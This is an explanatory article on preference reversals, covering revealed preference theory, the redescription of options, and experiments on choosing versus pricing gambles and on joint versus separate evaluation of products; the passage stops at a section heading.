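# When choices reverse: how stable preferences are, and which values lie behind them

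## What it means for a preference to change

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, given their beliefs and circumstances. Someone who would take tea over coffee, knowing what is in each cup, prefers tea. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use such rankings to explain much of human behaviour, and economists tend to assume that the rankings stay the same during a study. Yet people often choose one option and later, or when asked differently, choose the other. Researchers call it a preference reversal when a person ranks A above B in one procedure, setting or state, and B above A in another.

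A woman bought coffee at the same counter every working morning for years. This month she is buying tea. Her preference may have changed, but there are at least five other possible explanations, and under any of them she may still rank the two drinks as she did before.

### Six ways to arrive at a cup of tea

The most ordinary explanation is price. Coffee has gone from £3 to £5, tea still costs £2, and she has other uses for the money. If both were free, she would take the coffee. Her budget limits what she can afford but doesn't determine how she ranks the options. Stafford retells a joke about this in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*. An economist and a friend walk past a sports-car dealership, and the friend wishes aloud for one of the cars. The economist replies that the friend doesn't want one, because someone who did would already have bought it. The friend meant that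 a sports car would be nice for someone with money to spare.

Or she has learned something, say that a morning coffee can spoil the following night's sleep. Decision theorists describe this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If she prefers tea to water, tea might get 7 and water 3. Hausman (2023) stresses in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that these numbers only record a ranking, and that utility in this sense is not a special good that people pursue. When the outcome is uncertain, the theorist multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results, so the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose a coffee followed by a good night has a utility of 10 for her, a coffee followed by a bad night 2, and tea 7 either way. When she thought that coffee ruined one night in five,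 its expected utility was 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and she bought coffee. Now she thinks it ruins three nights in five, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and she buys tea. Her choice has changed because the probabilities she assigns have changed, while her utilities for the outcomes have stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and may well drop the preference if she stops believing it.

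Her own condition may be different. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste better, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. In this literature, a state is a condition of the person that affects what an option is worth to her, and utility is state-dependent when an option's value varies with the state. Coffee might be worth 8 and tea 5 on a quiet morning, but coffee 3 and tea 6 on a nervous one. If the customer at the counter has had a month of difficult meetings, the same four numbers account for both her years of coffee and her month of tea. Boredom can also change what an option is worth, as in the forum post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, where the writer might want oranges only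 after a week of eating apples.

Not everyone would count this as stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the effects of blood sugar on eating and of hormones on sexual behaviour among the evidence that preferences do change. The disagreement is partly about how to count preferences, since a theorist who includes a person's bodily state in the ranking finds one preference where a theorist who leaves it out finds two.

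When someone's choice reverses, the way the question is asked may have changed. Suppose a woman used to nod when the man at the till said "coffee?", and now she orders on a screen that lists tea first. An elicitation procedure is a task used to measure a preference, such as choosing, pricing or rating. Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent procedures give the same ranking. If she picks tea over coffee, she should not then name a higher price for the coffee. People violate this requirement, most famously when they choose one gamble over another but put a lower price on the one they chose. One interpretation of such results is that people had no ranking to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, some authors think that people construct their overall preferences when those preferences are elicited, influenced by the context and the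 wording.

Choices can also vary through decision noise, which is random variation in a person's answers around a stable preference. A customer who slightly prefers coffee might order it seven mornings in ten and tea on the other three. Somebody who watched her on two mornings would see different orders 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and might report a reversal, so a researcher who asks each person only twice cannot easily rule out noise. A month of nothing but tea would be much stronger evidence of a change, since noise alone would produce even five teas in a row only about once in four hundred tries.

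The last possibility is that her taste has changed. Prices, beliefs, mornings and the till are as they were, but she has lost her liking for coffee and has ordered tea for weeks. In the numbers above, the value of a coffee followed by a good night has dropped from 10 to 6. Only this case is a change of preference in the strict sense, because her ranking changes while her beliefs and circumstances stay fixed. At her old estimate of one bad night in five, a cup is now worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, the same value that the worry about sleep produced. So even an observer who knew the value she puts on a cup of coffee couldn't tell from it whether she had changed her mind about sleep or now likes coffee less.

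It takes care to tell a change in belief from a change in taste, because news can change a taste without giving any reason for the change. Suppose she hears a revolting story about the café's coffee machine and learns the next day that it was false. If the story had changed only her beliefs, she would go back to coffee, but if the smell still turns her stomach, the story has changed what she likes.

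### What the receipts can show

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of demand on observed choices alone, without preference or utility as hidden causes. This grew into revealed preference theory, in which a person reveals a preference for X over Y by choosing X when Y was available. A customer who buys coffee when she could have afforded the tea on the menu reveals a preference for coffee. Under the theory's central consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks X over Y from one menu never picks Y over X from another.

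Someone who bought coffee last month and tea this month, from the same menu at the same prices, has broken the rule. An economist who kept the old price lists can rule out price, but cannot use more receipts of the same kind to distinguish among the other five explanations.

This problem matters in practice when economists use past choices to predict new ones, which is now their main use of Samuelson's tools. Beck imagines an observer who sees Thoma's tea drinker only on days without a meeting. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation, but it fails to predict her choice on the first day she has to be calm. Beliefs cause the same problem. In another case Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, and anyone who infers that she likes wasabi will predict her next meal badly. Receipts leave out the everyday kind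 of explanation that Thoma (2021) gives, in which a person drinks from the mug because she thinks it holds coffee and because of what she prefers to drink. Hausman concludes that without information about beliefs, nobody can infer preferences from choices or choices from preferences.

Defenders of the choice-only view can respond by counting the belief among the circumstances, so that "prefers avocado" means "takes avocado when she believes that it is avocado". But according to Beck, the philosopher Francesco Guala objects that this brings back the psychology the theory was meant to do without. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since an economist who has to find out what Sam believed is no longer working from choices alone.

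The method also assumes that preferences are fairly stable over time. Hausman counts five axioms behind the economic use of preferences. Economists typically state only two: that a person can rank any two options (completeness), and that someone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z (transitivity). The other three are that rankings do not change with the context, that they stay largely the same over the period of study, and that together with beliefs they determine choice. Inferring a single ranking from purchases on different days requires assuming that the ranking did not change between them, so those purchases cannot also prove that assumption.

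To tell the explanations apart, somebody has to change one thing at a time and watch whether the coffee comes back.

| If she buys tea because of | she should return to coffee when |
|---|---|
| the price | both drinks cost what they used to |
| a belief | she learns that the story about sleep was wrong |
| her state | she has a quiet morning |
| the way of asking | the till goes back to the old question |
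| noise | she orders again, on most mornings |
| her taste | nothing above is enough |

Taste is what remains when the other explanations have failed, which makes it an easy thing to announce too early.

### "Tea when tired"

A theorist who dislikes reversals can also deny that the two choices were between the same things. Tea when tired is one good and tea when rested is another, so a person may rank them differently without inconsistency. This is often sensible. Hausman considers someone who prefers bread to cereal at breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. He suggests treating bread when butter is available as a different alternative from bread when it is not. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells Amartya Sen's example of a guest who chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over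 a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one when the host will get the other. These choices form a cycle, which disappears once the alternatives are described in a way that includes manners.

The philosopher John Broome asked how far theorists can go in splitting one option into several. His character Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home, so his preferences form a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. A theorist can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two options, home-instead-of-Rome and home-instead-of-mountains. From most to least preferred, Maurice's order is then home-instead-of-Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home-instead-of-mountains.

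Any pattern of choice can be made consistent in the same way. If we label every option with the minute at which a person faced it, she never faces the same option twice, so she can never contradict herself. A utility function that assigns 1 to everything she took and 0 to everything she left then fits every choice she ever made. But it predicts nothing, since her coffee at 8.10 on Monday has no bearing on what she will order on Tuesday. Broome called this the emptiness problem. If any redescription is allowed, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choice. According to *Objects of revealed preference*, the method of inferring utilities from choices also fails, because it needs the same option to appear in more than one choice. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people value only bundles of commodities. That assumption rules out caring about what is left for the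 host, so the utility functions misdescribe people who do.

Broome himself offers two ways to limit this splitting of outcomes. Under the first, two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the second, they may count as different without such a reason, but the person must then be indifferent between them. Both require someone to judge which preferences are reasonable, which is hard to accept for anyone who holds, with Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own. James Dreier tried a less demanding test, which is to ask Maurice whether he really cares about the comparison, that is, whether he would take home-instead-of-Rome over the mountains, a choice he can never actually face. Mamou answers with Mauricette, who makes the same circle of choices because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick.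 Her choices look as sensible as Maurice's, yet nothing in her story suggests that she would pass the test. For Mamou, decision theory starts from a description of the options and cannot establish whether that description is legitimate. The debate continues, and Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises attempts to rescue the requirements of rationality by splitting outcomes in this way.

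Researchers who study reversals without trying to settle what is rational may need only a more modest rule. Beck describes Thoma's proposal to include a feature in an option's description whenever the person would choose differently depending on whether she believed the feature was present. "Before a meeting" can pass, and a theorist who includes it must predict that she will choose tea before the next meeting, whereas "on the morning of 4 March 2025" cannot be tested because that morning will not recur.

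George Stigler and Gary Becker took redescription furthest. In 1977 they argued that economists could treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, provided they looked past the goods people buy to what people want from them. On their account, a woman who gives up shoulder pads wanted social distinction all along, and different clothes now provide it. This is persuasive for fashion but less so for heroin, which they treated as an input to a commodity they named "euphoria". The drug acts directly on the brain and could well change those underlying wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is hard to describe self-restraint or the refinement of a taste without supposing that tastes can change.

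### Where the two choices differ

Reversals differ in what changed between one choice and the other. Sometimes the procedure changes, as when a person chooses one of two options but then prices or rates the other higher. Sometimes the task stays the same but the presentation changes, with the options worded differently, put in another order, or shown beside a third option that hardly anyone takes. Both kinds of reversal can happen in a single sitting, with prices unchanged and the person in much the same physical state. They are therefore hard to reconcile with a settled ranking, though a new presentation may still carry information, as when a customer takes the first item on a menu for a recommendation.

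In other cases, the person's state or the time left until the outcome has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that someone might prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but on the same day also prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If she still has this pattern of preferences 50 days later, she will take the single apple, reversing her earlier choice.

Sometimes years pass between the choices. Between the ages of ten and forty, a person's income, beliefs, body and tastes all change, so a long interval gives tastes the most time to change but also makes that change hardest for a researcher to isolate.

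All of these reversals concern particular things, which people often want for the sake of something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether somebody would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something because the person believes it will cause something else she wants. Desires can also depend on further values in other ways. The woman at the counter may have wanted coffee to wake her up, which strong tea also does, or she may have come for the ten minutes of talk, which she gets with either drink. In both cases, she could switch to tea without any change in the value behind her choice.

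## Why people choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other

Researchers who study preference reversals favor gambles with printed odds because these rule out several ordinary explanations. Everyone knows the odds, so beliefs about them need not differ between tasks. A person can also choose between two gambles and name a price for each within an hour, which leaves little time for her tastes or income to change. If she still ranks the gambles differently in the two tasks, the most likely causes are the tasks and random variation in her answers.

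### The bets and the prices

An experimenter shows a participant two bets side by side and asks which she would rather play. The safe bet gives a 90 per cent chance of $10, the long shot gives a 10 per cent chance of $90, and otherwise each pays nothing. Both have an expected value, or average payout, of $9 (0.9 × $10 and 0.1 × $90). At another point, the participant sees each bet alone, imagines owning it, and states the lowest price at which she would sell it. People who pick the safe bet should ask more for it, but many ask more for the long shot.

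To give people a reason to state their real price, experimenters often use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. After the participant names her price, a random device makes an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays it. Suppose the long shot is worth $6 to her. Asking $6 avoids two mistakes. If she asks $8 and the offer is $7, she keeps a $6 bet that she could have sold for $7. If she asks $4 and the offer is $5, she sells a $6 bet for $5.

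The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted the reversal from an experiment they reported in 1968, in which people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chance of winning, while their prices depended mostly on the amount to be won. They then built pairs of bets in which one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes one such pair. The first bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The second had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Each bet pays about $3.85 on average.

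They published three experiments in 1971. In two of them the winnings were imaginary and participants earned an hourly wage. In the third, people played or sold the bets for points, which the experimenters later turned into between 80 cents and $8. Braga gives the results as shares of all the choices people made:

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher | Favoured the same bet in both tasks |
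|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary winnings, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Imaginary winnings, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| Real winnings, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

The first column of figures shows the standard reversal. Braga argues that the imbalance between the first two columns, rather than their total, challenges economics, because people can answer somewhat randomly and still be doing the best they can. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the imbalance again in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers bet their own money.

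The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the effect to disappear under proper controls. They described their 1979 experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They paid one group a flat $7 whatever they answered. The other group played or sold bets for real money, but only one task, drawn at the end, counted, so that earlier winnings could not change anyone's attitude to risk. By Braga's account, when people chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time in the flat-fee group and 70 per cent of the time in the group with money at stake. Grether and Plott also suspected that the word "sell" might prompt people to haggle, so they asked other participants for the exact sum that would leave them indifferent between the money and the bet. Reversals were about as frequent.

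Other sceptics had only a little more success in eliminating reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the nominal stakes by a hundred and found reversals on 45 per cent of safe-bet choices, compared with 67 per cent for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's data. Reilly told people the expected value of each bet, which made reversals less frequent, but they remained common. In *Preference Reversals* (2016), Alós-Ferrer, Granic and Wagner review the literature and put the usual rate of standard reversals at 40 to 80 per cent and of opposite reversals at 5 to 30 per cent.

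### Four explanations

Perhaps people report their preferences accurately in both tasks, but the preferences run in a circle. Someone might take the long shot over $9, take $9 over the safe bet, and take the safe bet over the long shot. She would then price the long shot above $9 and the safe bet below $9, yet choose the safe bet over the long shot. Regret theory, which David Bell, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the early 1980s, allows circles of this kind. If it explains the reversals, the same circles should turn up when people only choose between pairs and never name a price.

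Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested for circular preferences in 1990 by adding choices between each bet and a sum of cash. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet but prices it at $8 and the long shot at $20, and is then offered $9 in place of each. If she keeps the long shot but gives up the safe bet, her preferences are circular. If she gives up the long shot for $9, she overpriced it at $20. If she keeps the safe bet, she underpriced it at $8. Tversky and his colleagues attributed the reversals mainly to the overpricing of long shots and partly to the underpricing of safe bets, according to Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017). They attributed perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the effect to circular preferences.

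Loomes and Pogrebna have two reservations about this diagnosis. First, participants could end up playing whichever bet they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices mattered, and someone who wrote $20 instead of $12 lost nothing. Second, a person's preferences may be circular only for a narrow range of cash sums, and an experiment with a few preset sums can easily miss that range.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people overprice bets because a price is an amount of money, so they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, but stop too soon. The full adjustment is $81 for the long shot, from $90 to $9, but only $1 for the safe bet. Someone who makes four-fifths of each adjustment will price the long shot at $25.20 and the safe bet at $9.20. In a straight choice there is no price to work out, so the prize doesn't get this extra weight relative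 to the odds. If they are right, people should overprice long shots a great deal and safe bets slightly, and reversals should become rarer when people value the bets in some unit other than money.

In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic went further and argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. Anchoring on the prize would be one way of doing this. The general view implies that different procedures will keep producing different rankings, but predicting which bet a given procedure will favor also requires an account of how people construct their preferences, such as anchoring.

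The remaining explanation is noise, which can make one kind of reversal much more common than the other. Suppose a person picks the safe bet 90 per cent of the time and prices it higher 60 per cent of the time, and that her errors in the two tasks are independent. She will pick the safe bet but price the long shot higher in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of cases, and do the opposite in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent. Standard reversals outnumber opposite ones six to one, although she favours the safe bet in both tasks. These figures are close to the 32.1 and 4.8 per cent that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with real winnings. The imbalance arises because she prices less reliably than she chooses. If she favoured the safe bet 90 per cent of the time in both tasks, each kind of reversal would occur in 9 per cent of cases.

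Noise can also produce apparent circles. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are indifferent between a safe bet and a long shot, and who value both at the same sum of cash. The experimenter happens to offer somewhat more than that sum. People are less sure about the long shot, so they choose it over the cash 27 per cent of the time, but choose the safe bet over the cash only 7 per cent of the time. The circle that matches the standard reversal then appears in 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6 per cent of cases, and the opposite circle in about 2.6 per cent. This difference would be significant on a routine statistical test, so researchers could wrongly conclude that these people's underlying preferences are systematically inconsistent.

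However, noise has limits as an explanation. If someone prices the safe bet higher more than half the time and her errors are independent, she will reverse on fewer than half of her safe choices. Grether and Plott found reversals on 70 per cent of safe choices. A group with mixed preferences could reach that figure only if many of its members really favoured the long shot and often chose the safe bet by mistake.

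### Asking the same people many times

Repeating the same questions can separate noise from the other explanations. In Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick chose eight times between a safe bet, with an 80 per cent chance of £12, and a long shot, with a 25 per cent chance of £50. Other questions came in between. They also chose between each bet and a range of cash sums, four times for each sum. Loomes and Pogrebna could then estimate the sum at which a person would take the cash half the time, which gives a value for the bet without asking the person to name one.

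The same people also valued each bet directly on four occasions. They moved a slider until they preferred the bet to the lower of two amounts, and the higher amount to the bet. The instructions avoided the words "price", "buy" and "sell", and the slider always began at zero so that the starting point could not favour either bet.

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from choices, the reversals nearly disappeared. Only 13 of the 184 people mostly chose one bet while valuing the other more highly, 12 of them in the standard direction. When people stated their values directly, 117 showed the standard reversal and one showed the opposite. Of those 117, 85 chose the safe bet all eight times but gave the long shot a typical value above £12, which is more than the safe bet could pay. The average stated value of the long shot was £18.32, while the same people's choices implied an average of £6.55.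 For the safe bet, the stated average was £8.87 and the average implied by choices was £8.18.

This result is strong evidence against circular preferences as the main cause, because people made hardly any circular choices when they only had to choose between bets. It is also evidence against noise alone as the cause, since the 85 people were fully consistent in their choices but still gave valuations far from what those choices implied. Loomes and Pogrebna add that the best-known noise model, which Pavlo Blavatskyy published in 2009, cannot produce such extreme reversals with these bets.

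Noise still contributes to the effect. People generally take longer to decide when two options are close in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that choices took longer when the person's prices contradicted them, as one would expect if many reversals involve bets the person values about equally. When participants ranked the bets instead of pricing them, standard reversals became rare, but choices in the remaining reversals were still slow. The researchers conclude that imprecise valuation explains why reversals occur, and that overpricing of long shots explains why most go in the same direction.

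### Prices pulled toward the middle

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024, revised October 2026), by the economists Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang, offers a different reason for the overpricing. They start from the idea that two options are easy to compare when one is better in every respect, and hard to compare when each has large advantages over the other. They measure ease of comparison by dividing the difference in value between the options by the total of the advantages on both sides.

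The safe bet and long shot from the start of this section show how it works for someone who cares only about average winnings. Compared with $7 in cash, the safe bet is $7 behind one time in ten and $3 ahead the other nine. Weighted by their chances, the sizes of these gaps add up to 0.7 + 2.7 = 3.4. The bet is worth $2 more than the cash, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.59. The long shot is $7 behind nine times in ten and $83 ahead once in ten, so its weighted gaps add up to 6.3 + 8.3 = 14.6 and its ratio is about 0.14. Both bets are worth $2 more than the cash, but this is much harder to see for the long shot.

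In the model, a person comparing two options receives a noisy mental signal about which is better, and the signal is more precise when the ratio is higher. When she chooses directly between the two, the noise leads to mistakes, but she still picks the better option more often than not. To price a bet, she has to find where it belongs in a list of cash sums whose order she knows perfectly well. If her signals carried no information, every position on the list would be equally likely and her best guess would be the middle. The noisier her signals, the closer her answer moves to the middle.

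Sensible prices for the long shot run from $0 to $90, with a midpoint of $45, and those for the safe bet run from $0 to $10, with a midpoint of $5. If the long shot's price moves a quarter of the way from $9 to its midpoint, she asks $18. If the safe bet's price moves a tenth of the way from $9 to its midpoint, she asks $8.60. She then prices the long shot at more than twice the safe bet, though she may slightly prefer the safe bet and usually choose it.

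Changing the unit should change which bet is hard to value. Suppose the experimenter asks a participant what chance of winning $90 would be as good as each bet. For the long shot, the answer is plainly 10 per cent. For the safe bet, she has to weigh a near-certain $10 against an unknown chance of $90. Any answer between 0 and 90 per cent could seem defensible, so her answer drifts up towards 45 per cent, the middle of that range. She now values the safe bet more highly, which matches her choice.

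Kenneth MacCrimmon and Smith had suggested something similar in 1986, pointing out that an unsure person has more room to overstate the price of a long shot than of a safe bet. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested the change of unit from money to probability by reversing the usual selling procedure. Participants started with cash and named the chance of winning a prize for which they would give up the cash. Reversals were less common than with money prices, and Blavatskyy's noise model could account for how often they occurred.

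Shubatt and Yang first tested whether their ratio predicts how difficult a choice is, using a collection of nearly 10,000 lottery problems and over a million decisions. When people faced the same problem twice, they changed their answer about 16 per cent of the time on the easiest problems by this measure and nearly 30 per cent of the time on the hardest. Shubatt and Yang then ran a reversal experiment with 151 people, using three safe bets, such as a 94 per cent chance of $4.75, and three long shots, such as a 19 per cent chance of $23.50. Everyone chose between pairs of bets. Each person was also randomly assigned to value the bets either in money or as chances of winning a fixed prize.

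People mostly chose the safe bets. But those who valued the bets in money gave the long shots higher median values in all nine pairings, by $0.88 to $1.50, although the gap could have been chance in three of them. Those who valued the bets in probabilities put the safe bets higher in every pairing, by 27 to 32 percentage points, so the reversal between the group's choices and its valuations disappeared. A parallel experiment with delayed payments gave the same result.

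The two tasks agree when people answer in probabilities, but those answers may still be inaccurate. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would value both a 94 per cent chance of $4.75 and a 19 per cent chance of $23.50 at about a 19 per cent chance of $24, the prize in the experiment. People's answers for the two bets differed by roughly 30 points. Dislike of risk could explain much of that gap, but on Shubatt and Yang's account some of it comes from the same drift towards the middle, which now favours the bet that people choose.

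A further experiment with 302 people supports the idea of a drift more directly. Participants who put cash values on chances of a prize overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones, a pattern economists usually treat as a feature of people's attitude to risk. Other participants started from a sum of cash and named the chance of the prize that would match it, and they showed the opposite pattern.

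If people anchor on the prize, they should also reverse less often when they value gambles in probabilities, so the change of unit alone cannot decide between the two accounts. Shubatt and Yang therefore asked people how unsure they were of their valuations. When people valued gambles in money, they reported 56 per cent more uncertainty for long shots than for safe bets. When they valued them in probabilities, they reported 16 per cent less. Among people valuing in money, the reversal rate was 15.6 percentage points higher for those with above-average uncertainty, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

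Loomes and Pogrebna's safe bet fits anchoring better. It could pay at most £12, so a drift towards the middle of the range should have pulled its price down towards £6. Instead, people stated an average value of £8.87, slightly more than the £8.18 their choices implied. Another bet, with an 80 per cent chance of £40, shows this more clearly. The middle of its range was £20, but the average stated value was £29.02, compared with £25.12 implied by the choices of a different group. Participants in that study used a slider rather than a list of prices, so this is not a clean test of the model, but both stated values were closer to the top prize than the values implied by choices.

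### The 2026 reanalysis

Researchers had usually tested for stable preferences by checking whether the share of people who choose the safer bet equals the share who value it more highly. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that this test is valid only if choosing and valuing are equally noisy. Suppose each person has one fixed value for each bet, and her errors are as likely to push an answer up as down. She will then favour the option she prefers more than half the time in both tasks, but the two rates may differ widely, like the 90 and 60 per cent in the worked example.

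O'Donoghue and colleagues applied weaker tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 newer ones. By the old standard, both sets appear to show preference reversals, since the safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72 per cent of the earlier experiments and 80 per cent of the newer ones. They required only that the share of people favouring the safer option fall on the same side of 50 per cent in choices and in valuations. Stable preferences imply this if they are spread symmetrically around the average and are unrelated to how noisy a person's responses are. The researchers could reject stable preferences in only 20 per cent of the earlier experiments and 12 per cent of the newer ones. This is the basis for the claim that 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences.

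But this kind of test is easy to pass. If the two shares could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, half of all possible combinations would satisfy it. The newer experiments allow a stricter test because the same people made choices and gave valuations, producing 68,448 linked pairs of answers. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted these pairs into 84 groups, each built around one valuation task. Assuming that preferences and errors follow bell curves, they estimated the average value implied by people's choices and the average value people stated. The two averages differed significantly in 77 per cent of the groups by one statistical method and in 82 per cent by another.

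The differences between choices and valuations had no consistent direction. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54 per cent of groupings by the first method and 48 per cent by the second. When people compared a sure sum with a bet, their choices tended to be more cautious if the bet had two possible outcomes, but their valuations tended to be more cautious if it had three. When they compared two bets with two outcomes each, neither choices nor valuations were reliably more cautious.

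O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that a failed test may mean the assumptions about noise are wrong rather than that preferences are unstable. Their data give some reason to worry about this, since the stated values are visibly lopsided around their average. The 84 groupings also leave out the classic experiment, in which people put separate cash prices on a safe bet and a long shot. The lack of a consistent direction in the results shows that choosing does not make people more cautious in general, but it does not change the evidence that people overprice long shots.

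Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment would fail even the loosest of the new tests, which assumes only that each person's errors are symmetric. Under that assumption, how often a person chooses the safe bet and how often they value it more highly must both be above 50 per cent or both below it. The two rates can therefore differ by at most 50 points, both for each person and for the group average. In the experiment, people chose the safe bet 80 per cent of the time, but only 25 of the 184 (14 per cent) gave it the higher stated value, a gap of 66 points. Stable preferences can fit this result only if errors are asymmetric. That is reasonable for a long shot, since a person who values a chance of £50 at £6 can overstate its value by £44 but understate it by only £6.

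### Whether there was a preference to measure

Most people in Loomes and Pogrebna's data chose consistently, which suggests that they already had a ranking of the bets before anyone asked. Of the 184 people, 127 chose the safe bet on all eight occasions. The values inferred from separate choices between a bet and cash contradicted the usual choice of only 13 people.

Someone who thinks preferences are constructed can answer that people may construct the same choice in the same way every time, for instance by looking at the chance of winning. The stated values give this reply some support, because they are consistent with each other. People who put a high value on one long shot also tended to put a high value on another, with a correlation of 0.92 (where 1 would be perfect agreement). But the correlation between the stated value of a long shot and the value of the same bet inferred from choices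 was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna read this as a sign of two different mental processes, each fairly consistent, and they decline to call either answer the true preference.

So consistency within one task is weak evidence that people have a ranking independent of the task. Agreement between tasks is better evidence. In the middle half of O'Donoghue and colleagues' groupings, the correlation between the attitudes to risk implied by people's choices and by their valuations was at least 0.31 to 0.42, and the real agreement is probably higher because noise lowers such correlations. Someone who is cautious when choosing tends to be cautious when valuing, which suggests that people bring some attitude to risk to both tasks.

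The claim that preferences do not exist until someone asks for them is too strong if taken literally. Slovic's claim that preferences are often constructed when people are asked for them is easier to defend. The best example is the cash price of a long shot, because people's answers depend heavily on the unit and procedure used. Whether to call that price a constructed preference or a biased report of a stable one depends partly on whether a model such as Shubatt and Yang's can predict the bias in advance for new bets and units. So far, their model has predicted the direction of several effects in advance.

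Governments also ask people to put prices on things they rarely buy. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that if the same pattern holds for environmental goods, a cost-benefit analysis based on what people say they would pay could favour projects that the same people would reject in a direct choice. Using the question that produces the fewest reversals would not be enough to solve this problem. Collins and James found that people whose answers contained more errors within a task sometimes showed fewer reversals between tasks, because a valuation method can reduce reversals simply by having the same distortions as choice.

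## How presentation reverses choices among products and treatments

A gamble's odds and prizes are stated in familiar units. The features of a second-hand book or a cancer treatment have no common unit, so people have to decide how much each feature counts. The weight they give each feature can change when they see the options one at a time instead of together, or when they are asked which one to reject instead of which one to choose.

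### One dictionary or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music students who wanted a second-hand music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the small, clean dictionary offered more on average than those shown the large, torn one. The gap among students who saw both was far too large to be chance. The gap between the separate groups was less certain, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten.

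Hsee explains the reversal by how easily people can judge each feature without a comparison, which he calls the feature's evaluability. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. So a student who sees only one dictionary relies mainly on the cover's condition. A student who sees both can tell that 20,000 entries is better than 10,000, and that advantage can outweigh the torn cover.

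He found the same pattern when students set salaries for two programmers, and again when they priced two CD players. The programmers differed in their grades, on a five-point scale the students knew well, and in how many programs they had written in an unfamiliar language. The CD players differed in how many discs they held and in their "total harmonic distortion", a measure of sound quality on which lower is better. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

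| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 programs and grades of 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 programs and grades of 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player with 0.003% distortion, holding 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD player with 0.01% distortion, holding 20 discs | $204 | $256 |

Hsee also used the CD players to test the explanation. He told some students that distortion ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent in most players on the market. Among these students, those who saw a single player offered $222 for the one with the better sound and $177 for the one that held more discs. Those who saw both offered $222 and $186. The reversal disappeared, although the players and the way of asking were the same.

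This result makes the reversal look more like ignorance than inconsistency. A student who sees both dictionaries learns something about music dictionaries that a student who sees only one does not know, though both may want the same things from a dictionary. In the terms used for the woman buying tea, their beliefs differ. But seeing two options together doesn't always improve people's judgment. A buyer who compares two CD players in a shop may pay for a difference in sound that she could never hear at home, where she will own only one.

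### Less ice cream for more money

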